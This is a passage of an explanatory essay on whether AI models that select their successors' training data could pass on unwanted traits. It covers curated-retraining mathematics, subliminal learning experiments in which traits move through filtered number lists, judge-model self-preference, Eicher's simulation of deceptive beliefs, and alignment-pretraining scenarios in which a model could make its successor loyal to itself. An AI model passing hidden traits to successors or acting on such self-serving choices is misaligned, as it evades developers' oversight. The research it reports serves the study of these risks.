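While the trait is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the trait multiplies by (1 − h)·exp(b) in each generation. If that product is at most 1, the trait dies out. Otherwise it settles at

s* = ((1 − h) · exp(b) − 1) / (exp(b) − 1)

The critical human share is h = 1 − exp(−b), which is about 18% here. (Zhao and colleagues' own convergence theorem doesn't cover a trait that is missing from the human data, but with a single trait one can solve the equation by hand.)

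| Human share | Trait after 10 generations | After 20 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 86% | 100% |
| 10% | 19% | 29% | 45% |
| 15% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| 20% | 7% | 5% | 0% |

In Adler's terms this is a superficial difference in kind. The human share varies continuously and nothing new enters the process at 18%, but below that value a trait that nobody asked for stays permanently instead of eventually being removed by human data. A company might rely on fresh human data to remove whatever traits its judge model adds. If it let the human share fall from 25% to 15% over several years, this would stop working once the share dropped below 18%, even though each step looked like the one before.

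The change at this threshold is more gradual than water freezing. The trait's long-run share rises smoothly from zero as the human share drops below 18%, and near 18% the trait's share changes slowly from one generation to the next. At a human share of 20%, the trait takes more than 70 generations to fall below 1%. Someone who watched only five generations would have trouble telling a human share of 15% from one of 20%.

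The sharp threshold also exists only if the human data lacks the trait entirely. If 10% of the human data shows the trait, it never dies out. It settles at about 26% when humans supply 20% of the data and at about 54% when they supply 10%, so the difference is again one of degree. The argument for a difference in kind is therefore stronger for traits that only models have than for traits that people have too.

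A stronger bias takes more human data to contain. At b = 0.5 the critical share of human data is 39%, and at b = 1, where the judge picks the favoured answer 73 times out of 100, it is 63%. A developer has to measure the bias to know whether the human share is high enough. A model can keep its older skills even when the share is too low. Pope cites work at Meta in which language models kept almost all their earlier performance when developers replayed 1% of the old data, but in the example above, a human share of 1% would leave the trait at about 94%.

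The experiments with images fit the general pattern. When Ferbach and colleagues mixed two parts of real photographs with one part of selected images, the ten classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attacker deliberately skewed the selection, and a limited amount of real data didn't offset this. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends using real data in every round because models trained only on their own outputs lose rare content even when no judge is involved.

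Human data also makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the judge. Zhao and colleagues prove that without it, a slight change in the judge's scores can lead to a very different final model, because the process ends at whichever outputs score highest. They prove stability when the share of reference data exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates, so the threshold is 75% for four candidates. A lower share may also be stable, but their proof for a limited number of candidates doesn't cover that case.

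The correction can come from a proof checker or a simulator instead of a person. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that whether evaluators are still checked against something the system doesn't generate itself matters more than whether the share of outside data stays above some minimum. This fits the tool view well where such a check exists, but no simulator exists for tact or honesty.

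### Drift without a judge

A chain of learners can change what it passes on even if nobody selects anything. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied how a language changes when each learner learns it from the previous learner's utterances. Their learners follow Bayes' rule, combining what they hear with a prior, which measures how readily they adopt each possible language.

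Suppose each learner then adopts a language at random, with a probability that matches how well supported it is. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chain converges to the prior. Write P(h) for the prior probability of a language h, which here stands for a hypothesis and not for the human share, and d for the utterances. If the languages of one generation already follow the prior, their utterances follow P(d), and the next generation's languages follow

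Σ P(h|d) · P(d) = P(h), summing over all d

so the prior reproduces itself. As long as the chain can get from any language to any other, it ends up there from every starting point. The first learner's data is a single piece of information, while the prior acts again in every generation. More data per generation slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends.

Learners who always adopt the best-supported language can exaggerate a weak preference. In one of Griffiths and Kalish's examples, with two languages and a 5% error rate, a 51% prior in favour of one language has the same long-run effect as a 94% prior.

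*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this to language models that train on their own text, treating a network's built-in learning tendencies as the prior. Passing on 50,000 passages per generation, far more than in typical experiments with people, slowed the amplification of bias but did not stop it. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to infer a model's prior from the results of such chains.

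This result partly supports the selection view by showing that later models can acquire traits that neither people nor a judge chose. But it also weakens that view, because if every successor starts as a fresh network with the same prior, the first model's peculiarities gradually disappear. The end result then depends on the architecture and training method, which people may well have picked. The first model has more lasting influence if its successors start from its weights, because their prior then includes what it learned. Griffiths and Kalish also left selection out of their analysis and warn that it could easily disrupt their result. Real development involves both the learner's own tendencies and a judge that selects the learner's data.

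### A simulated population

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated generations of models in which those that score higher on a test are copied more often into the next generation. Each model is a bundle of abstract "beliefs". A belief has a true value, meaning the good or harm it would do in the world, and an alignment signal, meaning how well it scores on the test. The correlation between the two, ρ, represents the quality of the test. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

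In the simplest version, with 50 runs per setting, the final share of deceptive beliefs averaged 34.7% when ρ was 0 and fell to zero when ρ was 1. Before any selection, the share at ρ = 0 would be 25%, so selecting with an uninformative test increased it. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed the final deceptive share, which stayed between 19% and 21% across selection strengths.

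Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 31.8% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. When it supplied half, 55.3% were. Part of the increase from 10% to 31.8% arises because Eicher counts any harmful belief that scores well as deceptive, and the neutral cluster, whose average value is close to zero, also contains some of these beliefs.

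One remedy, an evaluator that improved over time, reduced deception but also lowered test scores, which a company might not accept. Another, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs, lowered the average true value when used on its own. Only combining both with random mutation reduced deception and raised true value while keeping scores about level.

The simulation is one author's toy model, with independent beliefs, identical evaluators and no trained networks. It illustrates selection by an imperfect test, but leaves out the step in which the selected model becomes the evaluator.

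### Where real training departs from the mathematics

The curated-retraining formula assumes that each generation copies the selected outputs perfectly. Under that assumption, retraining only changes how common existing outputs are, so later models can never produce anything the first model couldn't. But real networks generalise, and training on one kind of output can change behaviour elsewhere. The formula may therefore miss the most worrying cases, in which a model passes on a trait through data that doesn't visibly contain it. Experiments are needed to establish whether this happens.

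It also assumes that the score never changes. Developers who notice a bias can stop the compounding by rewriting the judge's instructions or replacing the judge. But a judge trained on its own selections might become more biased over time. The programming language illustration also simplifies by treating one trait as separate from everything else. If the favoured answers were also slightly worse by the human criterion, that criterion would counteract the bias in every round, and would outweigh it if the bias were small enough.

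Large developers also usually pretrain each model on a vast stock of text, much of it written by people, rather than training it only on its predecessor's filtered outputs. The human share is therefore high in pretraining, but it can be close to zero in a later stage where models write the tasks, the answers and the grades. A single figure for the whole process would hide this difference.

Finally, the formula describes a model that learns from its own outputs alone, while the web contains text from many models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analysed two models that train on both their own and each other's outputs. They prove that the pair reaches a stable state if the share of real data is above some threshold. The proof requires a well-behaved loss function, which large neural networks don't have, but their experiments gave similar results. In the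 single-model theory, more human selection always brings a model closer to what people prefer. With two models, Zhang and colleagues found that adding human selection to one can weaken that improvement or even reverse it, because the change affects the other model, whose outputs then feed back into the first. A company could therefore increase human selection for its own model and end up with one that fits its users' preferences less well.

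## Do traits pass from a model to its successor in experiments?

A model can pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it, at least under some conditions. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025, calling it subliminal learning, and published the study in *Nature* in 2026. Other experiments measure whether judge models have steady biases and how far the choice of training text changes a model's values. None of these experiments covers the whole loop that the selection view describes.

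### Learning a favourite animal from numbers

The basic experiment has four steps.

1. Experimenters give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls. They either train it on examples or write the trait into its system prompt, the standing instruction a model reads before each conversation.
2. The teacher does an unrelated task, usually continuing lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
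4. Experimenters train a student on the remaining lists and then ask it, for instance, what its favourite animal is.

The student model often gives the teacher model's answer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher told to love wolves.

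Cloud and colleagues got the effect with computer code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers. The trait still transferred after their format filter removed 23–38% of the number lists. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in Qwen. Nief and colleagues later found transfer for more animals in Qwen and confirmed the effect in Google's Gemma 3, though not in Meta's Llama 3.1. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes comes to prefer a related colour instead of the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the effect beyond text-only language models.

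In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model or closely match in behaviour. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher gets its trait through a small training step v that lowers some loss L. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on any inputs x at all. Let J(x) describe how the outputs change when the weights change. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)v, so with a squared-error loss, a small imitation step of size η moves the student's weights by

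u = η · E[J(x)ᵀ J(x)] · v

and therefore

u · v = η · E[‖J(x) v‖²] ≥ 0

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, even if x is a list of numbers and the trait concerns owls. A sufficiently small step therefore can't take the student further from the trait, as measured by L. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument fails. The theorem constrains only the direction of the step, so the transfer could be zero, and it doesn't cover long training runs.

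Researchers have offered two explanations for how the student picks up the trait. Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different digits. When they hid these positions from the student during training, most of the transfer disappeared. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a system prompt about cats acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector. Removing that vector from the student eliminated nearly all of the effect.

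As with Thompson's compiler, reading what passes from one generation to the next won't reveal the trait. An engineer could mask the divergence tokens, but finding them requires comparing the teacher with other versions of itself, which means already having some idea of the trait.

In all of these experiments the teacher writes the data, whereas a laboratory's judge model often only picks from existing text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains a closer variant, logit-linear selection, which Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026. A teacher with a trait in its system prompt scores existing preference data, and experimenters keep the items that best agree with the teacher. Aden-Ali and colleagues also found that ordinary language can carry a trait between models with different architectures, and suggested that most of Cloud and colleagues'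 attempts across models failed because they used numbers. If so, a developer can't rely on a different base model for protection. But the experimenters deliberately gave the teacher the trait and selected data for agreement with it, whereas a real judge would apply a criterion and its bias would be a by-product.

### When the trait doesn't get through

The strongest counter-evidence concerns the training method. Most open-model experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition:

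W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank r limits how complex the addition can be. Nief and colleagues varied r and found that transfer rose and then fell as r increased. For wolves, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Cats transferred best at rank 8, and dolphins did not transfer at any rank they tried. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

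The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers had been trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Nief and colleagues removed that prompt at test time, the rate fell to 12.9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact and an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also found the effect reliable only under low-rank training, but interprets low rank as part of how the transfer works.

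Nief and colleagues saw no traits pass between models when training changed every weight. This matters for successor models because pretraining also changes every weight. The evidence from OpenAI's models is harder to interpret because Cloud and colleagues trained them through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method that service uses.

Filters can also stop the transfer, although so far mostly by accident. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained eight teacher models to favor owls, varying only the random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One of the teachers with a very low share answered mostly in words, so its student had little to train on and the trait died out. Teachers with larger adapters wrote about owls in 72–83% of their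 answers when asked for number lists. The filter removed most of those answers, and the students of these teachers hardly mentioned owls.

It is unknown whether a hidden trait survives when a student model learns from several sources. Vo and colleagues list this among the open questions, and it is the most important one for large developers, because their models learn from many sources at once.

### Following a trait through ten generations

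Vo and colleagues also ran the first long chains of models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that named the owl, had it generate 30,000 number lists, filtered them, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that remained. That copy generated the lists for the next, and so on for ten generations, with only the first model trained on examples that mentioned owls.

The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer. Averaged over three chains, its students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. The trait faded, with the largest loss in the first step, but ten generations didn't remove it. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem suggests the trait should fade here, because every learner starts with the same prior and no judge favours owls.

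Besides behaviour, Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's internal activations had moved in the teacher's direction. The tenth generation still kept about 57% of the teacher's shift. The decline followed a power law fairly closely, and if that pattern continues, doubling the number of generations would reduce the shift by only about 7% more.

When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their activations still pointed in the owl direction on every question. The researchers then took the difference between a tenth-generation model's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original's. With the same empty prompt, the original began mentioning owls in about 19% of its answers. A developer who tested such a successor only with an empty system prompt would wrongly conclude that the trait was gone.

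Vo and colleagues tested only one harmless trait in one model, with low-rank training throughout. They also picked two of the three chains because the teachers in those chains produced lists that passed the filter at high rates, so the results show that a trait can last this long, but not how often it does.

### Do traits grow?

The selection view requires traits to grow stronger over generations, not just survive, as the bias does in Pope's example of the biased data filter. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested for this growth with seven traits, including flattery, cynicism about people, superstitious optimism and general misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend. The data contained the traits openly. Each model learned from its predecessor's answers or documents, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini,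 rated from 1 to 100 how strongly each generation showed the trait. The study counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the starting model's in the fourth cycle or later.

When models simply imitated their predecessors, traits mostly persisted or faded. One trait lasted at least 20 cycles without growing. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs with documents, and the growth in runs with chat answers was fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but fell almost to nothing with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times with new random seeds, and the trait never grew. Models with amplified traits also tended to break down, and one ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis.

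Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs and pushes it towards the preferred one and away from the other. In each cycle, they treated the latest model's output as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Traits grew across a wide range of settings when each new model continued from its predecessor's weights, and the answers stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences got shorter. The growth almost entirely disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

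This fits the theory of curated retraining, in which growth comes from a consistent preference. The result also suggests that any developer could counter the growth by restarting from an earlier model instead of adding one round of preference training on top of another. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and they caution that the results may not hold at the scale of the largest developers.

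The experiment still doesn't have a model choose the training data. GPT-4o-mini only measured the traits. The experimenters set the preference for newer outputs by hand, to imitate users who come to like what they are used to. A large literature on judge models addresses what a model would prefer if it made the choice.

### Do judge models favour their own answers?

The best-known early study is by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who had three language models compare summaries of news articles. Models favoured their own summaries, and those better at recognising their own text favoured it more. A model that often picks its own summary may have written the better one, so this preference isn't necessarily judge bias.

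Later studies tried to separate the two. One approach uses questions with checkable answers, so that a vote for a wrong answer can't be deserved. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) applies the same idea to open-ended tasks, using a panel of three unrelated models as the standard of quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a gap in both. A judge faces its own wrong answers precisely on questions it can't solve, where it may be voting more or less at random. They therefore added a control:

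surplus = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's equally bad answer)

Both votes are against the same better answer. The surplus is positive if the judge favours its own answers and about zero if it just can't tell which answer is better.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The effect reversed on the two news-summary datasets that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries almost half the time, but chose other models' equally poor summaries about 20 percentage points more often.

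The remainder was not negligible and was concentrated in stronger models. On a general knowledge test, the surplus was 19 points for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B, though each figure comes from fewer than 60 questions. Developers will usually want their most capable model as judge, so the average over all models may understate the problem.

Other results on self-preference conflict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after allowing for quality and for how generously each judge scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared models' rankings of their own medical answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers, and found that every model ranked its own answers more favorably. The bias remained in seven of eight judges without the scoring guide, and hiding the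 models' names made little difference. The studies measure different things on different tasks, but self-preference seems to exist in some judges, vary a great deal and usually be smaller than the early work suggested.

A model and its successor usually belong to the same family, so for successor models, a judge's preference for its relatives matters more than its preference for itself. The evidence for favouring relatives is also somewhat steadier. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never scored their own output, but they still raised the scores of models in their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, found that most judges favoured related models more than human raters and unrelated judges did. A study of "preference leakage" by Dawei Li and colleagues found that judges also favour models related to them by inheritance, which is close to the relationship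 between a model and its successor.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used two open model families to test whether further training changes which stories a model prefers when it acts as a judge. Each stage of training made the models' own writing more predictable, but their preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point. Training did make their judgments depend more on an answer's length and position. The small change in preference is mildly reassuring about one kind of drift, though only within a single model's training.

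### A shared taste for model-written text

Model judges show a much larger preference for text by any language model over text by people. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024; expanded and published in 2025) used a design from research on job discrimination. It paired human-written descriptions of real products from a shopping site with descriptions that a language model had written from the products' features. Models then chose which product to buy, seeing every pair in both orders. The study did the same with abstracts of scientific papers, and the published version added film summaries.

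To separate bias from quality, Laurito and colleagues asked people to choose between the same descriptions without knowing who had written them. They counted a result as bias only where models picked model-written text more often than people did. In the published version, the five models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 77–95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The result for paper abstracts was less clear because people in the 2024 version also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so the models may partly have been responding to better writing.

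If we treat the human choices as the intended criterion, the product figures imply a judge bias b of about 1.8 to 3.5 in the curated-retraining formula, compared with 0.2 in the programming-language example. This comparison is rough because the models were choosing products, not training examples, and Laurito and colleagues called their first human baseline preliminary.

The same five models wrote and judged the texts, so the published design can also test whether a model favours its own writing in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 choices, accounting for each writer's general appeal to the judges and each judge's general liking for model-written text. The remaining preference for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. The true figure is probably no more than about 4. Żatuchin discloses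 running a company with a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can recompute the figures from public data. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

If each judge model favoured only its own outputs, developers could partly cancel the bias by adding a competitor's model as a second judge. A shared bias is in one way worse for them, because a second judge doesn't help if both models favour the same model-written style.

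### Changing values by changing the text

Even a strong bias in the judge would matter little if the choice of data had no lasting effect on a model's values. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested for such an effect directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. Only the training text about AI differed between the models.

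- The first read ordinary web text.
- For the second, a list of blocked terms removed most discussion of AI, which cut about 9% of the documents.
- The third read ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- The fourth read ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. They chose misaligned actions that would be useful to an AI system with almost any goal. In one scenario, the model designs its successor's training and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents described situations like those in part of the test, so the researchers held back 1,503 scenarios and based no documents on them.

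| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misbehaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 preference pairs. This narrowed the differences but didn't remove them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on scenarios the documents covered, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, with a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2%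 when they were added throughout.

After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that greater exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out of a model. So the choice of data does change a model's values, but not always in the direction the data would suggest, and a person approving a judge's selection could easily misjudge its effect.

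The filter is perhaps the most relevant part of the experiment for the selection view. It applied a crude rule about subject matter, and misaligned choices fell by 14 to 18 points. A judge model instructed to drop low-quality speculation about AI would make a similar choice, and its developers might think of it as routine cleanup. But in this experiment people decided what to add and remove, and language models wrote the roughly 15 million synthetic documents to their instructions. The experiment shows that whoever chooses the training text can influence a model's values, but not that a model choosing the text would move those values away from what its developers want.

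Each scenario was a single multiple-choice question, the models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition. They also left out the heavy reinforcement learning that large developers now use, which might reduce the difference further.

### Which links have evidence

The table sets out the chain that the selection view needs, and how far the experiments go for each link.

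| Link | Evidence | Reach of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A trait passes through filtered, unrelated data | Cloud and colleagues, with several replications | One generation, usually with a shared base model; absent when Nief and colleagues trained all weights |
| A trait passes through the selection of existing data | Aden-Ali and colleagues | One generation, with a trait that experimenters put in |
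| A hidden trait survives many generations | Vo and colleagues | Ten generations of one small model, with the trait fading |
| Judges favour model-written text more than people do | Laurito and colleagues | Large for product descriptions, in models up to 2024 |
| Judges favour themselves or their relatives | Roytburg and colleagues, among others | Real in some judges, often small, disputed |
| The choice of text changes values after post-training | Tice and colleagues | One generation of small models, with people choosing |
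| A trait grows over generations | Roe and colleagues | Reliable only when preference training continues from the previous weights |
| A language-model judge's own bias grows in the successors it selects data for | No direct test | Theory, and an image generator with a fixed classifier as judge |

The selection view depends most on the last link. Ferbach and colleagues' experiment with lopsided images comes nearest to testing it, but their judge was a separate classifier that never changed. *The Alignment Game* (2025) analyses how repeated selection by a model's owner and its users could lock a model into a narrow range of behaviour, but its demonstration with a language model concerns only the length of answers. No published study appears to have let a language model choose its successor's data, made that successor the next judge, and measured over several generations whether a bias nobody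 asked for grows. Researchers could run such an experiment by adapting Vo and colleagues' chains, with a judge in place of the format filter and a varying share of human text mixed in.

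## Which development decisions do models make today?

No published experiment has run the whole loop, but AI companies already run parts of it in their everyday work. How much they delegate to models depends on the decision. Each decision involves proposing options, setting a selection criterion, applying it to particular cases and approving the result, and a person or a model can do each step. Defenders of the tool view mostly point out that people nearly always set the criterion and approve the result. Judge bias arises when a model applies the criterion, because instructions in ordinary words leave room for interpretation.

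### Data

People wrote much of the text that models learn from in pretraining, but models now make many of the decisions about which of it to keep. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text that the company Hugging Face published in 2024 for anyone to train on, is a well-documented example. Its makers built it in five steps.

1. They wrote a prompt that asked for a score from 0 to 5 for a page's educational value and described what earns each point.
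2. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored nearly half a million web pages with this prompt.
3. They trained a small classifier to predict the scores, because running a large model on every page would have cost too much.
4. The classifier scored a collection of about 15 trillion tokens, and they kept the pages that scored 3 or more, about 1.3 trillion tokens.
5. They trained small language models on the text left by different cut-offs and compared their test scores.

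People wrote the criterion here and chose the cut-off. They also foresaw that Llama 3 might favour highly technical pages, such as summaries of research papers, so their prompt stressed school-level knowledge. If Llama 3 also slightly preferred a certain tone or political outlook in "educational" writing, the classifier would have learned that preference too, and the more than 13 trillion discarded tokens were far too many for people to read and check.

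Meta similarly used Llama 2 to help select Llama 3's pretraining data. It described its quality requirements to the chat version of Llama 2, had that model label web documents, and trained a small classifier on the labels. Llama 3 is therefore a successor of Llama 2 in the sense relevant to the selection view. But this was only one round of filtering, and Meta combined it with other filters, so the compounding described by the theory of curated retraining had little chance to start.

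Both of these filters have a written standard that anyone can read. DataRater, which Dan Calian and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has none. It learns from the results of training which examples are worth training on. Let θ(η) be the weights a model ends up with when a rater with settings η has decided how much each example counts, and let L be that model's error on text held back from training. The program looks for

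η* = the η that minimises L(θ(η))

The method estimates how a small change in the ratings would have changed the later error, and adjusts the rater accordingly. The final ratings mostly matched common sense, with low values for garbled or badly scanned text.

This is close to the automated architecture search that defenders of the tool view often cite. People choose the held-back text, and anyone can recompute the score. But if a company used answers from its best current model as that text, the rater would learn to prefer whatever makes the next model resemble the current one. The older model would then determine most of the content of the criterion the company set.

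Approval works differently for data than for code. Developers approve the filter rather than each document, usually based on how well small models perform after training on the data it lets through. Those tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. The crude filter in Tice and colleagues' experiment changed how often a model chose misaligned actions, which a developer who looked only at a test of school knowledge would have had no reason to expect.

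### Rewards

In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, an early and influential case of a model applying rewards. They wanted to train a model to handle harmful requests well without having people label large numbers of harmful answers, so they wrote short lists of principles in plain English and had a model label the answers according to them.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a provocative request, criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model gives two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a judge model reads both together with a principle. The training label is the judge's relative confidence that A is better:

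label = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

A second network learns to predict these labels, and its score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. Because each label is a probability rather than a yes or no, even a slight bias in the judge affects the training signal. When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, its labels were close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model's responses became extreme. Bai and colleagues therefore limited those labels to between 40% and 60%, which also reduced the effect any bias could have in a single comparison.

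The training data contained about 135,000 comparisons by people, all about helpfulness, and about 183,000 by the judge model, all about harmlessness. People therefore supplied about 43% of the comparisons overall, but none of those about harmlessness. They influenced harmlessness only through the principles, the choice of requests and their checks on the finished model.

Anthropic replaced its short list with a much longer document in January 2026. According to the company, Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers for future versions of itself, and the drafters asked earlier versions for comments on it. People settled the wording, but models now have a small part in proposing the criterion as well as a large part in applying it.

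Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, judges its own answers during training, whereas Constitutional AI used a separate model as the judge. On tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 writes several answers and compares them in pairs against rubrics, or written scoring guides. Some rubrics state general values such as clarity and objectivity. Others forbid known tricks for winning approval, such as opening with praise for the user's question. A third group, written by Moonshot's data team, covers particular kinds of instruction.

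Moonshot made some rubrics mandatory but let K2 weigh the others against its own prior preferences. In the notation used earlier, where a judge's score r is the intended criterion c plus a bias b, the company deliberately left room for b. To correct for this, it kept updating K2 as a judge throughout training, using tasks with checkable answers, on the theory that a judge that gets better at recognising correct answers will also get better at matters of taste. That theory is plausible for some qualities, but a mathematical proof gives no information about whether a condolence letter is tactful. Moonshot itself warned that the rubrics may bias the judge toward answers that sound confident, even where the question is ambiguous.

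Having a model create training environments also delegates some decisions about scoring, because each environment has its own rule for scoring the outcome. The company employee whom Toner and colleagues describe asked for about a thousand AI-made environments and could discard any of them. Reading them all at ten minutes each would have taken about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, so he probably read a sample and relied on automatic checks for the rest. If so, a person set the criterion in outline, and a model filled in much of the detail that a successor would train on.

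### Learning rules

A model's rewards define which behaviour counts as good, and a learning rule determines how the model's weights change in response. People had always designed the best learning rules, but in 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a machine had discovered a rule for reinforcement learning that outperformed many human designs.

Their system works on two levels, much like DataRater. On the lower level, a population of agents, each controlled by a neural network, plays Atari video games. On the upper level, another network, the meta-network, acts as the learning rule that determines how the agents' weights change after each stretch of play. The system then estimates how a small change in the meta-network would have affected the agents' scores, adjusts it in the direction that would have raised them, and repeats the process. The resulting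 rule did better than several human-designed ones on the games used to find it and on some new tasks. It improved further with more computing power and more varied environments.

This does little to challenge the tool view, although it might look like the clearest case of AI designing AI. People chose the games, the scores came from the games themselves, and Oh and colleagues defined the range of rules that the search could consider. A fundamentally different conception of reinforcement learning lay outside that range, and someone would have needed a new idea to include it. The search also advanced through a long series of small improvements, which is unlikely to keep producing inventions indefinitely.

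A better learning rule also doesn't help people choose the right reward. Chat models became prone to flattery partly because users reward it, and a more efficient learning rule would make such a model better at flattery. The discovery therefore supports Pope's claim that algorithms are mostly neutral about values. In this case, people chose the upper-level score, which is the choice that matters for a successor's traits.

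Language models that write code could search a wider space of learning rules, in a way that looks more like how a human research community works. Their own preferences would also influence which rules they tried, though a game score would still determine which ones were kept.

### Experiments

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the figures depend on how slow the starting code was, so real training runs shouldn't be expected to speed up by that much.

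In this test, people set the goal and the measure of success, and the model supplies only the method, as one would expect on the tool view. A researcher at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe gave a similar account of everyday work. His contribution was to choose tasks well, and on those tasks models could do in half an hour what would have taken him hours.

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, published in April 2026, gave models more freedom. The question came from alignment research: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The project measured success between two reference points. The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers:

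share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Agents running on Claude proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. They recovered 97% of the gap, while two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22.50 an hour.

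The comparison slightly favors the agents, because two people working 40 hours each would have spent only a tenth as many hours. That difference matters in practice because a company can start more agents in an afternoon but can't add researchers that quickly. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic says that the agents designed every experiment within those limits, and that setting the direction was the only meaningful role left to a human.

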